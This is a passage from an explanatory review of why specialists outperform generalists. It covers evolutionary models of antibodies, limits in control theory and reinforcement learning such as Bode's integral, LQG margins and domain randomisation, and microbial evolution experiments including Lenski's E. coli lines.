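Even without dilution, a population may fail to find a generalist design because such designs are rare. Sachdeva, Husain and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists*, using the example of antibodies, the immune proteins that bind to viruses. During an infection, the cells that make antibodies mutate and compete, and those whose antibodies bind well multiply. A specialist antibody binds one strain of a virus such as HIV, while a generalist binds many.

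The first model represents an antibody and the patch of virus it binds as rows of 19 sites, each in one of two states. The antibody works if at least 15 sites match. Two viral strains share 12 sites and differ at the other 7. All working antibodies are equally fit, so generalists, which bind both strains, have no disadvantage, but they make up only about 1.3% of the working designs. In a constant environment, random mutation gradually turns a generalist's descendants into specialists because many more of the working designs are specialists.

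Sachdeva and colleagues simulated populations of up to 500 cells that met the two strains in turn. The cells began as perfect matches to the first strain, three mutations away from the nearest generalist. With fast switching, the population usually died out before any cell found a generalist design. With slow switching, generalists appeared, but their descendants drifted back to being specialists. An intermediate speed worked best because it gave cells time to find generalist designs and then killed the specialists before the generalists were lost. Sachdeva and colleagues estimate that each turn should last long enough for a lineage to collect about 3.5 to 8 mutations.

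If the population starts too far from any generalist, finding one takes longer than losing it, and no fixed speed works well. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore started with long turns and made each one five-sixths as long as the last. The population found generalists during the long turns and kept them during the short ones. This schedule did better than any fixed speed.

These results also matter for vaccines, which could present several strains at once or one after another. Presenting them together is equivalent to very fast switching only if an antibody must bind every strain to survive. Sachdeva and colleagues note that experiments haven't settled whether it must. If binding any one strain is enough, specialists survive a mixed vaccine, and generalists displace them only under finely tuned selection.

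Sachdeva and colleagues' second model adds fitness valleys, regions of poor designs between the good ones. It also makes the generalist peak 20% lower than the specialist peaks, so it does include a trade-off. When the environment switches quickly, the population responds only to the average of the two environments and so stays stuck near its starting point. With slower switching, each change pushes specialists off their peak and in a new direction, until some reach the generalist peak, which stays in place when the environment changes. When the researchers built the peaks from the antibody sequences of an HIV patient, alternating the strains produced generalists, but presenting them together did not.

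Wang and Dai (2019), in *Evolving generalists in switching rugged landscapes*, examined how similar the two environments should be for generalists to evolve. Each design has 12 sites, and each site's contribution to fitness depends on the states of several others. The more of these interactions, the more separate peaks the landscape has. They made the second environment by keeping some of the contributions and reversing the rest. A generalist is a design that is a peak in both environments. They followed every possible starting design uphill, switching environments each time it reached a peak, and averaged the results over 1,000 pairs of landscapes.

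If the environments had too little in common, there were no shared peaks. If they were very similar, specialists had few routes to a shared peak, because a switch rarely moved them far. The chance of reaching a good generalist was highest at intermediate similarity and with a moderate number of interactions. Shared peaks were fitter on average than other peaks when the environments shared at least 9 of 12 contributions with few interactions, or at least 7 with many. Wang and Dai did not vary the switching speed. They assumed that populations reach a peak before each switch, and only speculated that an intermediate speed would be best.

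In other theory, fast change favours generalists. *Evolution in a Changing Environment* (Baronchelli et al., 2013) models generalists that are less fit than well-adapted specialists. Specialists dominate when the environment is stable, and generalists take over when it changes quickly, if the mutation rate is low. But that model starts with an infinite population that already contains generalists, so they only have to survive fast change. In the antibody model, generalists have to evolve first, and fast change leaves no time for that.

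The same reasoning can be used to promote generalists or to hinder them. *Roadmap on biology in time varying environments* (Murugan, Husain and colleagues, 2021) discusses vaccine schedules that would steer the immune system towards generalist antibodies, and changing doses of antibiotics that would slow the evolution of bacteria resistant to several drugs.

### How to tell a lag from a forced cost

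A single measurement can't distinguish these mechanisms from a forced trade-off, since in both cases the generalist scores below the specialist in the specialist's home environment. The difference should appear as the populations keep evolving. If the two environments stay constant, diluted selection should produce a gap that widens while the specialist adapts faster and then narrows as the specialist runs out of useful mutations, whereas a gap caused by a forced trade-off should remain. A short experiment can also hide a forced trade-off, because a population far from the trade-off front can improve in both environments until it gets there. Visher and Boots give this as one reason why no-cost generalists may be temporary.

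Some of the lag would persist for as long as the generalist divides its time, because harmful mutations keep arriving. Raising the mutation rate should increase this part of the lag and make specialists lose their unused abilities faster. If antagonistic pleiotropy is responsible instead, the same mutations that help a specialist at home cause its losses elsewhere. Those losses should appear early, when the specialist is adapting fastest, and recur in separate populations that acquire the same mutations. Losses through mutation accumulation should come later and vary more between populations.

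Population size predicts the lag less reliably. Large populations remove mildly harmful mutations more effectively, which should shrink the lag. But in Draghi's simulations without recombination, a larger population or a higher mutation rate increased clonal interference and tended to worsen the lag in adaptation to the rare environment. With free recombination, this trend disappeared.

Crossing two specialists is a sharper test of whether a trade-off is forced. If separate genes control performance in A and B, as in Draghi's model, some offspring can inherit the A genes of one parent and the B genes of the other, and match each parent in its home environment. Under a forced trade-off, no combination of genes can do this. If no offspring match both parents, the evidence for a forced trade-off is weaker, because the two sets of genes might work badly together for other reasons.

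Putting a ready-made generalist into a constant environment tests the scarcity argument. If the generalist is merely rare and has no disadvantage, it should disappear only as fast as mutation turns its descendants into specialists. If a forced trade-off puts it at a disadvantage, specialists should displace it at a speed set by the size of that disadvantage.

Comparing the fitness of many evolving lineages in two environments can suggest a trade-off that does not exist. Lineages that gain most in environment A may gain least in B simply because clonal interference allows only one useful mutation to spread at a time. Draghi cites work by Gomez and colleagues (2019) in which this happened.

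## Theory: limits on robust control and on learning for unknown conditions

Biologists have to infer trade-offs from the performance of organisms, but engineers can often write down a machine's equations and prove limits on how well controllers can perform. Some of these proofs cover every controller in a very broad class. Others cover only controllers without memory or of a fixed size, and those limits can disappear when the designer adds memory or makes the controller larger.

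### Bode's sensitivity integral

A feedback controller measures an error and acts to reduce it. In some noise-cancelling headphones, for example, a microphone inside the cup picks up the noise that reaches the ear, and the speaker plays an opposing sound. The sensitivity S at a given frequency is the size of the remaining disturbance divided by its size without the controller. If S is 0.1, the controller removes nine tenths of the disturbance, and if S is 2, the controller doubles it.

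The engineer Hendrik Bode proved in the 1940s that the values of S at different frequencies constrain one another:

∫₀^∞ ln S(ω) dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

Here ω is the frequency. The unstable poles describe motions that grow without feedback, such as a balanced stick falling over, and the real part of each pole is the growth rate. Without unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so any suppression at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

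Suppose a controller for a stable machine cuts disturbances to a tenth over a band 10 radians per second wide. This contributes 10 × ln 0.1, or about −23, to Bode's sensitivity integral. If the controller can spread the resulting amplification evenly over the next 90 radians per second, it makes disturbances there 29% larger. If it has only another 10 radians per second, it makes them ten times larger. An unstable pole with a growth rate of 2 per second requires the amplification to contribute another 6.3 to the integral, which raises the 29% to 38%. The integral alone would allow the amplification to spread thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, so the limit matters most when the machine's slow response narrows that range.

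The formula applies to a linear system with fixed settings, one measured signal and one action, that is stable once the controller is running. The combined response of controller and machine must also fall off at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω². If it falls off only as fast as 1/ω, suppression can exceed amplification.

Under these assumptions, the waterbed effect is an impossibility theorem. If each disturbance frequency counts as a separate condition, a controller that is excellent at some frequencies must do worse at others than no controller would. Adding memory does not help, because the theorem covers linear controllers with any amount of memory. The theorem does not cover a controller that detects which frequencies are present and retunes itself, and such a controller could move the amplification to frequencies where disturbances are weak.

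### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

Linear-quadratic control is the standard mathematical model of engineered control. The machine's next state is a linear function of its present state and the controller's action, and the optimal controller minimizes the average of squared error plus squared effort. If the controller can measure the whole state, the optimal controller has a guaranteed safety margin. The machine remains stable as long as its response to the controller's actions is more than half as strong as the model assumed, with no upper limit.

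Real controllers often have only partial, noisy measurements. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller estimates the system's state with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's predictions with the measurements, and then acts on the estimate. It is optimal if the model is right, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

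The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one measurement and one action. Let m be the machine's true response to the controller, as a multiple of the assumed response. Doyle showed that the machine can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight the designer puts on error relative to effort, and σ is the assumed strength of the random disturbances. With q = σ = 1, the limit is about 1.06, so an actuator 6% stronger than modelled makes the machine unstable. As q and σ grow, the range of safe values shrinks towards m = 1 from both sides. Doyle added that machines that are stable without a controller can be fragile in the same way.

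Not every controller for this machine is fragile. An engineering note titled *doyle counterexample* lists the margins of several designs for the same example. The LQG controller with q = σ = 1 tolerates multiples from 0.92 to 1.06, while a variant that assumes extremely strong noise tolerates 0.474 to 167. A simple industrial controller, which reacts to the error, its running total and its rate of change, tolerates any multiple above 0.333, so the fragility comes from optimising for one model.

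### Designing for the worst case

Robust control, which developed from the late 1970s onward, drops the assumption that the model is right. The designer specifies a set of models that might be true and chooses the controller whose highest cost over that set is lowest.

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. The counterpart to robust control is the robust Markov decision process, in which the designer knows only a range for those probabilities and looks for the policy with the highest total reward under the worst probabilities in the range. Most versions let the worst case differ from state to state, as if a floor could turn slippery wherever the robot most needs grip. A program can then solve the problem one state at a time, and a policy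 without memory is good enough. But this assumption exaggerates the danger if the whole floor has the same friction.

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give an example small enough to calculate by hand. An error grows by 5% per step unless the controller corrects it, and random noise is added at each step. The cost per step is error² + 1000 × correction². The designer doesn't know the growth factor of 1.05 and has to choose a correction proportional to the error. The equations give these results:

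| Growth factor the designer assumes | Correction per unit of error | Stable for growth factors up to | Cost at the true factor of 1.05, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.04 | unbounded |
| 1.05 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 1.10 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| 1.80 | 1.24 | 2.24 | 14.3 |

A designer who trusts an estimate of 1.01 gets a controller that lets the error grow forever. Designing for 1.1 prevents this, but the control cost is 29% higher than that of the best controller for the true factor. With the broader design for 1.8, the cost is 14 times as high.

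The performance lost to robustness also depends on the machine. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies linear machines exposed to random noise and to an adversary that chooses the most harmful disturbances. The adversary receives a penalty of γ² for each unit of squared disturbance, so a large γ means a weak adversary. The robust controller is the best one against this combination of noise and adversary. The performance loss is its extra control cost, compared with the ordinary optimal controller, when there is only noise.

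Lee and colleagues proved that, for large γ, the performance lost to robustness is at most proportional to σ²/(γ⁴ν) and at least proportional to σ²η²/γ⁴, where σ² is now the strength of the noise. Doubling γ therefore divides both bounds by about 16. ν measures how easily the controller can push the machine in the direction that is hardest to influence. In an articulated lorry, for example, the driver steers the cab directly but can move the trailer only through the hitch. A larger ν lowers the upper bound. η measures how strongly disturbances build up in the machine when the ordinary optimal controller runs it, and a larger η raises the lower bound.

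They found similar bounds for estimating a machine's state from partial measurements, which depend on how much the measurements reveal about each part of the state. In their simulations, machines that were both hard to push and hard to observe had an especially steep trade-off.

The lower bound proves that, under the theorem's conditions, the best controller against the adversary cannot also be the best one without it. But the bounds compare controllers with fixed settings, so the theorem doesn't cover a controller that could infer from recent disturbances that there was no adversary and switch to the ordinary design.

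### The two-floor problem

Suppose a robot has to take ten steps on one of two floors. Only action L works on one floor, and only action R works on the other. Each step that works earns a point. The floors look identical, but the robot can tell whether a step worked.

| Controller | Score on the L floor | Score on the R floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L specialist | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Coin-flipper without memory | 5 | 5 | 5 |
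| Tries L and remembers the result | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Has a floor sensor | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without memory, a controller can only choose L with some fixed probability p. It scores 10p on one floor and 10(1 − p) on the other, so it averages 5 whatever p is. More training or a larger network cannot change this, but remembering one result raises the average to 9.5, which removes nine tenths of the loss. No controller without a sensor can average more than that, because its first step is a guess.

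The loss from not knowing the condition in advance depends on how long the job lasts and how much damage a mistake does. Over 100 steps, the controller with memory still loses only half a point on average. Memory is worthless in a one-step job. It is also worthless if a wrong step breaks the robot, because the controller that tries L first then scores either 10 or 0.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that a condition can be hidden in effect even when the controller can see everything it needs. In their example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Training favours the map because the robot can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking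 is the better strategy in new zoos, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

After limited training, many possible worlds fit everything the robot has experienced, and the robot cannot tell which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues model this by drawing one of these worlds at random for each attempt and hiding the choice from the controller. If the model assigns the right probabilities to the possible worlds, the controller that does best in the model also has the best expected score in new conditions. This controller generally needs memory, and the best controller without memory may have to choose some actions at random.

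In one experiment, a program had to name the item of clothing in a picture, and it lost a point for each wrong guess until it got the answer right. A standard learning algorithm settled on one answer per picture, so when it was wrong about a new picture it repeated the same mistake. A version that ruled out its wrong answers did better. Suppose a picture has an 80% chance of showing a shirt and a 20% chance of showing a coat. Guessing "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.2 points on average. Without memory of earlier guesses, the best strategy is to guess "shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third, which loses 0.8 points on average. Always guessing "shirt" loses a point at every step if the picture shows a coat.

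Ghosh and colleagues proved that standard methods of adding randomness to every decision can perform arbitrarily badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the controller should be in each situation.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a controller in a simulator whose properties, such as friction, masses and sensor noise, change at random between attempts. Engineers hope the real machine will be similar enough to one of the simulated ones for the controller to work on it.

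*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) analyses a larger version of the two-floor problem. One of M simulators matches reality, but the controller doesn't know which. With unlimited simulated practice, it has learned the policy with the best average score across the simulators. It then runs in reality for H steps, earning between 0 and 1 per step. Since practice is unlimited, its loss relative to a specialist for the real machine is not due to too little training.

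They proved that the loss is at most about D√(M³H log(MH)), where D is a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as jobs get longer. If every pair of simulators differs clearly somewhere, the total loss grows only roughly as the cube of log H. These results require memory, without which the worst-case loss grows in proportion to H, as it does for the coin-flipper.

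Chen and colleagues also proved that for any policy, even one with memory, there is a set of simulators in which it loses at least about √(DMH). Telling similar environments apart takes many noisy observations, and the controller gets less reward while it collects them. If some mistakes are irreversible, so that D is unbounded, the loss can grow in proportion to H even with memory.

The upper bound includes the factor M because training for the best average can concentrate losses in one simulator. Suppose that some policy would lose at most 5 points in each of 20 simulators. The policy with the best average can lose at most 100 points in total, but all 100 could fall on the one simulator that matches reality. For continuous parameter ranges, Chen and colleagues divide the bound by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real machine. Tripling the range of friction, for example,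 can triple the bound, though not necessarily the loss.

One remedy is to fit the range to recordings from the real machine. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, proved that the fitted range converges to the machine's true properties as recordings accumulate. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the recordings can distinguish the true properties from every alternative mixture.

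However, training in simulators that are close to reality doesn't guarantee safety. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to the real environment, yet the trained policy breaks a safety limit in the real one. Changing how often each simulator appears in training does not help.

Fujinami and colleagues compared averaging over plausible models with two alternatives: trusting the best estimate, and preparing for the worst case. The excess cost of all three eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of experiments on the real system. Averaging and trusting the estimate achieve the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. The bound for the worst-case design is larger, and they conjecture that the difference is real. In their simulations, designing for a range of models helped most when data were scarce. Averaging and the worst-case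 design both stabilised the system after fewer experiments than trusting the estimate did, but the worst-case design then improved more slowly.

### What a little memory can do

The limits depend on the type of controller. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with two systems. At each step, the error is multiplied by 1.1 in one system and by −1.1 in the other, and the controller adds a correction. No correction proportional to the current error stabilises both systems. The specialist for 1.1 subtracts 1.1 times the error, which removes it in one step. In the other system, the same rule multiplies the error by −2.2 at each step, so after ten steps it is about 2,700 times as large.

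A controller that remembers one step can stabilise both systems by subtracting 0.21 times the previous error. Two uncontrolled steps multiply the error by 1.21 in either system, so the controller can tell from the previous error which way to push. This generalist still corrects errors more slowly than a specialist, shrinking them by only about 15% per step in the long run. Part of the difference comes from its fixed linear rule. Without noise, a controller that compared two successive errors could identify the system and then act as the specialist.

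In a second example, the unknown is whether a push moves the system up or down. Fujinami and colleagues report that no linear controller, with or without memory, stabilises both versions. This result applies only to linear controllers, because a nonlinear one could push once, measure which way the system moved and use that to set the direction of its later pushes.

The length of memory a controller needs to handle three or more linear systems is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can always find it. Fujinami and colleagues therefore lengthen the memory step by step during training. For ten simulated pendulums with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5, the control cost fell substantially once the controller used the current state and the four before it. Their proof that training finds the best controller applies only when the systems are sufficiently similar.

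*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) keeps the controller memoryless and assumes that one rule can stabilise every system. Its method updates the rule in steps small enough to keep all the sampled systems stable. If no single rule can do this, as with the factors 1.1 and −1.1, the method has no valid starting point.

### Several tasks in one network

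Even when the task is always known, a controller can lose performance if it has too little capacity for everything it must learn. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) proves this for networks that pass all tasks through a shared layer of limited capacity. As unrelated tasks accumulate, performance per task must eventually fall unless the capacity grows. Suppose the layer can carry 10 bits of information and each task needs 4 bits of its own. Two tasks fit, but with three, at least one must lose information. If all the tasks need the same 4 bits, any number will fit.

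This impossibility theorem holds only for a fixed capacity. A designer can remove the limit by enlarging the shared layer or giving unrelated tasks separate parts of the network. But the coin-flipper on the two floors lacks information, so a larger network would not help it.

Tasks can also interfere even when there is enough capacity, because two tasks may push the same weight in opposite directions during training. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) describes earlier methods that reduce this conflict by rebalancing the tasks' weight updates or removing the conflicting parts of those updates. It proposes a statistic for detecting when a shared representation can no longer support all the tasks.

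Conflicting weight adjustments do not by themselves prove that a performance loss is unavoidable. Two tasks may call for opposite changes to a weight early in training even though another setting of the whole network would serve both equally well. A better training method could then remove the loss without enlarging the network. Training alone cannot remove the loss if the network is already on the trade-off front for its size.

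## Selection experiments on living organisms

Bacteria and yeast divide fast enough for researchers to follow thousands of generations, so specialists and generalists can be evolved from the same ancestor and compared. Researchers start several replicate populations from one strain, keep some in a constant environment and others in a varying one, and regularly move a small sample of each into fresh food. At the end, they test every population in every environment. Many microbes survive freezing, so a thawed sample of the ancestor can compete against its descendants in the same flask. Comparing replicates helps researchers tell whether a change happens repeatedly or happened once by chance.

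*Experimental evolution with E. coli in diverse resource environments* describes 42 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that evolved under seven regimes, which supplied one food, two foods together or two foods in turn. After 2,000 generations, all the populations were fitter than their common ancestor. Replicate populations tended to differ more from one another when the food fluctuated.

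Many of these experiments measure only whether a specialist has become worse than its ancestor in environments it no longer meets. *Hunger Artists*, a study of yeast, treats such a loss as the test of a trade-off, because a specialist that only improves less elsewhere has lost nothing. Measuring the cost of generality also requires populations that evolved as generalists, which the best-known experiment lacks. That experiment can still show why specialists lose abilities, and therefore whether a generalist would have had to lose them too.

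### Twelve populations on glucose

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began a long-term experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli* in shaken flasks at 37 °C, with glucose as the only food that the ancestor could use. Every day a hundredth of each culture goes into fresh medium, where the bacteria double six or seven times. By 20,000 generations, their fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%. In the doctoral dissertation *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, Cooper (2000) asked whether adapting to one environment necessarily causes losses in others, and which genetic process causes any losses that occur.

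The possible explanations for the losses were antagonistic pleiotropy and mutation accumulation, the gradual decay of unused abilities. Only antagonistic pleiotropy would mean that the mutations that improved growth on glucose also caused the losses.

In a 2000 *Nature* paper, Cooper and Lenski tested how well *E. coli* populations that had evolved on glucose could use other foods. They used commercial plates whose wells hold 95 different foods and a dye that changes colour when cells respire. Respiration had fallen sharply on many of the foods. Most of the decline had come early, while fitness on glucose was rising fastest, and separate populations showed the same losses. Cooper and Lenski took both patterns as signs of antagonistic pleiotropy, in which mutations that help on glucose do harm on other foods.

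Mutation accumulation seemed too slow to explain this. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, points out that the ancestor's rate is about one mutation per thousand generations, so only a handful of neutral mutations could have spread by then. The populations also never fell below about five million cells, and selection in a population that large removes all but the mildest harmful mutations. Some populations had evolved defects in DNA repair that raise the mutation rate about a hundredfold, which should speed up any mutation accumulation. These "mutators" respired on a somewhat narrower range of foods, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

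Temperature experiments seemed to support the same conclusion. Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001) reported in *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations* that the populations had become thermal specialists, and that growth at hot and cold extremes had declined no more in the mutators than in the others. Cooper was more guarded in a 2000 interview with The State News, Michigan State University's student newspaper, saying that the two mechanisms always occur together and are hard to separate.

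### Respiration against growth

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration tests and again found broad losses. But in the same tests, the evolved bacteria also respired less than their ancestor on glucose, the food they had been adapting to throughout the experiment. One population had evolved to eat citrate, a chemical in the medium that its ancestor could not use under the experiment's conditions, yet it respired no more on citrate than the other populations did. Because the tests missed both of these known improvements, they are poor evidence of losses.

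Leiby and Marx measured growth rate, which is closer to what selection acts on in the flasks. They grew each strain on one food at a time, in nearly the same medium as the original experiment, and shook the plates because cells in still plates run short of oxygen. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the cells respired but did not grow. Even with these cases excluded, respiration accounted for only 18% of the variation in growth rate. Leiby and Marx concluded that the evolved bacteria had become worse at changing the dye's colour under the conditions of the dye plates, which looked like a loss of ability on nearly every food.

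At 20,000 generations, growth rates supported the opposite conclusion, with growth faster than the ancestor's in 165 cases and slower in 99. By 50,000 generations, losses outnumbered gains by 167 to 119. Respiration had fallen in many populations on most of the foods tested, so the choice of foods should have made losses easier to find.

Growth rate also declined less consistently across populations than respiration did. At 20,000 generations, respiration had fallen in an average of 11.3 of the 12 strains per food, but growth rate had fallen in only 5.3. On a few foods, however, nearly every strain grew more slowly.

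Splitting the counts by mutation rate shows where the later losses came from.

| Generations | Strains | Grew faster than the ancestor | Grew more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | Mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | Normal mutation rate | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | Mutators | 39 | 115 |

At 50,000 generations, the mutators' growth rates had fallen in three quarters of the cases, while the other strains still had more gains than losses. Five of the seven mutator strains grew more slowly on almost every food. Leiby and Marx suggest that one of the two exceptions became a mutator late, and that the other lives on material from dead cells, so selection continued to maintain its ability to use other foods.

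Leiby and Marx also tested for damage to the proteins. Random changes to a protein usually make it less stable, and unstable proteins often work better at lower temperatures. When they lowered the temperature from 37 °C to 30 °C, the mutators recovered growth in 35 of the 61 cases in which they had stopped growing altogether, compared with 6 of 23 for the other strains. Mutators from 20,000 generations showed no special sensitivity to temperature, so the repair defect alone does not cause the sensitivity.

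Leiby and Marx also used a model of the bacterium's metabolism to measure how differently it processes each food from glucose. If adapting to glucose worsened performance on other foods through metabolic conflict, the losses should have been largest on the foods processed least like glucose, but there was no such relationship.

Antagonistic pleiotropy still explains some of the losses, such as the early loss of the ability to use ribose in every population. It could also explain losses that the populations don't share, because different populations may acquire different helpful mutations, and the same mutation can have different side effects depending on the rest of the genome. Later mutations may also have worse side effects than early ones. Leiby and Marx say that the only sure test is to alter the genes and measure each mutation's effect separately. Their comparison of mutators with other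 strains avoids some of these difficulties, but it relies on a few populations that became mutators on their own, and a higher mutation rate also produces more helpful mutations, which may have side effects.

Cooper accepted that both processes had narrowed the bacteria's diet, and that the mutators' decline became evident only after 50,000 generations. The late decline also weakens the 2001 temperature result, because Cooper, Bennett and Lenski compared mutators with other populations when little damage had accumulated. Judging by the growth evidence, the bacteria lost most of their breadth because they had stopped eating the other foods. A generalist that had continued to eat them would probably have kept most of these abilities without growing more slowly on glucose.

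Some of the unexpected gains occurred because the flasks contain more than one food. The bacteria excrete acetate while growing on glucose, and dying cells release their contents. By 20,000 generations, growth had improved most consistently on acetate. Other gains may come from mutations that help in laboratory conditions generally.

### How well adapted the ancestor is

The strongest evidence that adapting to one temperature can reduce fitness at another comes from bacteria that had already adapted to the laboratory. In *An Experimental Test of Evolutionary Trade-Offs During Temperature Adaptation*, Bennett and Lenski (2007) started with an *E. coli* strain that had evolved at 37 °C for 2,000 generations. They kept its descendants for another 2,000 generations at 32 °C, 37 °C, 42 °C or a daily alternation between 32 °C and 42 °C. They then moved 24 lines to 20 °C for 2,000 more generations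 and tested them at 20 °C and 40 °C.

On a scale where the common ancestor's fitness is 1, the lines gained an average of 0.118 at 20 °C and lost an average of 0.094 at 40 °C. The loss was statistically clear in only 15 of the 24 lines. One line gained fitness at both temperatures, by 0.086 at 20 °C and 0.122 at 40 °C. Bennett and Lenski retested that line at 40 °C with more replicates and again found a gain.

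The correlation between a line's gain in the cold and its loss in the heat was 0.006, practically zero. If each helpful mutation carried a proportionate penalty, the lines that gained most should have lost most. Bennett and Lenski concluded that trade-offs between these temperatures are general but not universal. Evidently, not every mutation that helps in the cold has to do harm in the heat.

The result also depends on the baseline. On average, the six lines that had lived at 42 °C before moving to 20 °C lost fitness at 40 °C compared with their immediate predecessors, even counting the one line that gained. Compared with the common ancestor, however, their fitness averaged 1.11 at 20 °C and 1.05 at 40 °C. The second figure is within the margin of error of 1, so as a group they gained in the cold without a detectable loss in the heat. Their time at 42 °C had given them an advantage that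 the cold only partly removed.

Populations that start out poorly adapted to the laboratory can improve in almost every environment. In *Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution*, Tarkington and Zufall (2024) kept 24 populations of *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled pond organism, at 24 °C or 37 °C for 4,000 generations. By the end, every population grew faster than its ancestor at both temperatures. At 24 °C, growth rate had risen by an average of 191% in the populations that evolved at 37 °C and 187% in those that evolved at 24 °C, so the populations that evolved at 24 °C had no advantage there over the others.

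According to *Temperature affects the repeatability of evolution in the microbial eukaryote Tetrahymena thermophila*, the contrast with *E. coli* is probably due in part to the ancestral *Tetrahymena* strains, which came from the wild and had spent only about 500 generations in the laboratory. For the first 2,000 generations, populations that improved at their own temperature also improved at the other one, because they were mostly adapting to laboratory culture. The populations at 24 °C then began to adapt specifically to their temperature, while those at 37 °C kept improving at both.

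Tarkington and Zufall also evolved 13 populations for at least 2,000 generations in media containing growth-inhibiting chemicals, such as salt, bleach or alcohol. A population's growth rate rose in its own medium but fell in a foreign one in only 35 of 135 comparisons. In 43 of 124 comparisons, a population improved more in a foreign medium than in its own. The three largest gains were all in foreign media, including one by a population that evolved in salt and was tested in sodium hydroxide. Most media had just one population, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a medium from chance.

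In both experiments, the populations gained most where the ancestor had performed worst, wherever they had evolved. Such broad gains can mask a trade-off.

### Populations that evolve as generalists

Satterwhite and Cooper (2015), in *Constraints on adaptation of Escherichia coli to mixed-resource environments increase over time*, evolved *E. coli* for 6,000 generations on two foods or on each food alone, then compared the generalists with the specialists on both foods. (This is Tim Cooper, not Vaughn Cooper of the glucose dispute.) For the first 4,000 generations, most generalist populations improved on each food as fast as the corresponding specialists. From generation 5,000, all the generalists did worse than the specialists.

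Diluted selection predicts the opposite timing, with a gap that opens early and narrows later. The late gap could mean that the populations had reached the trade-off front. It could also mean that the generalists had run out of mutations that help on both foods, even though a better generalist design existed several mutations away. Evolving the populations for longer would help distinguish these explanations.

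Legros and Koella (2010), in *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, found a clear cost of generality in a much shorter experiment but could not identify its cause. They evolved a single-celled parasite for 13 generations on one of four genetic lines of mosquito, on a mixture of the four, or on each in turn. Specialists infected 73.7% of mosquitoes from the line they had evolved on and 53.5% of those from the other lines. Generalists infected 63.4% after evolving on the mixture and 63.6% after alternating between lines, about 10 percentage points less than specialists on their own line. Across all four lines, generalists infected slightly more mosquitoes than specialists, 63.5% against 58.5%, but that difference could be due to chance.

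Over thirteen generations of alternation, the generalist parasites spent only three or four generations on each mosquito line. Legros and Koella acknowledge that this might have been too little time to adapt to each host. They also could not freeze the parasite, so they had no ancestor to test and cannot tell whether the specialists had improved on their own host, deteriorated on the others, or both. The result also depended on the measure, because among infected mosquitoes the parasites' evolutionary history made no detectable difference to the number of spores they produced.

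Evidence from yeast suggests that generalists can lag behind specialists without antagonistic pleiotropy, in which mutations that help in one environment do harm in another. Fasanello and colleagues evolved 448 lineages for 500 generations at different doses of salt or copper. The dose stayed at 0%, 40% or 80% of the level that kills the ancestor, or alternated daily between two levels. In the salt experiment, lineages that adapted to the highest dose lost fitness without salt, and vice versa. In the copper experiment, lineages that adapted to one extreme lost no fitness on average at the other, and those that evolved without copper often became fitter in it.

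Yet in both experiments the average lineage from an alternating regime fell below the straight line between the two specialists, which this study uses as the level expected if generalists have no disadvantage. Antagonistic pleiotropy cannot be the whole explanation, because specialists on copper did not lose fitness elsewhere. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that the generalists were adapting more slowly and had not finished adapting.

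Of the 105 generalist lineages in the salt experiment, 58 fell clearly below the line, 30 lay on or near it, and 17 were clearly above it. In the copper experiment, the counts were 46, 34 and 8 out of 88. These counts probably understate the disadvantage of generalists somewhat. The test could detect only differences of more than about 2.2%. The line also joins the averages of the specialists, so the luckiest generalists are being compared with typical specialists, and the best specialists might have matched them.

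### When two jobs need opposite settings

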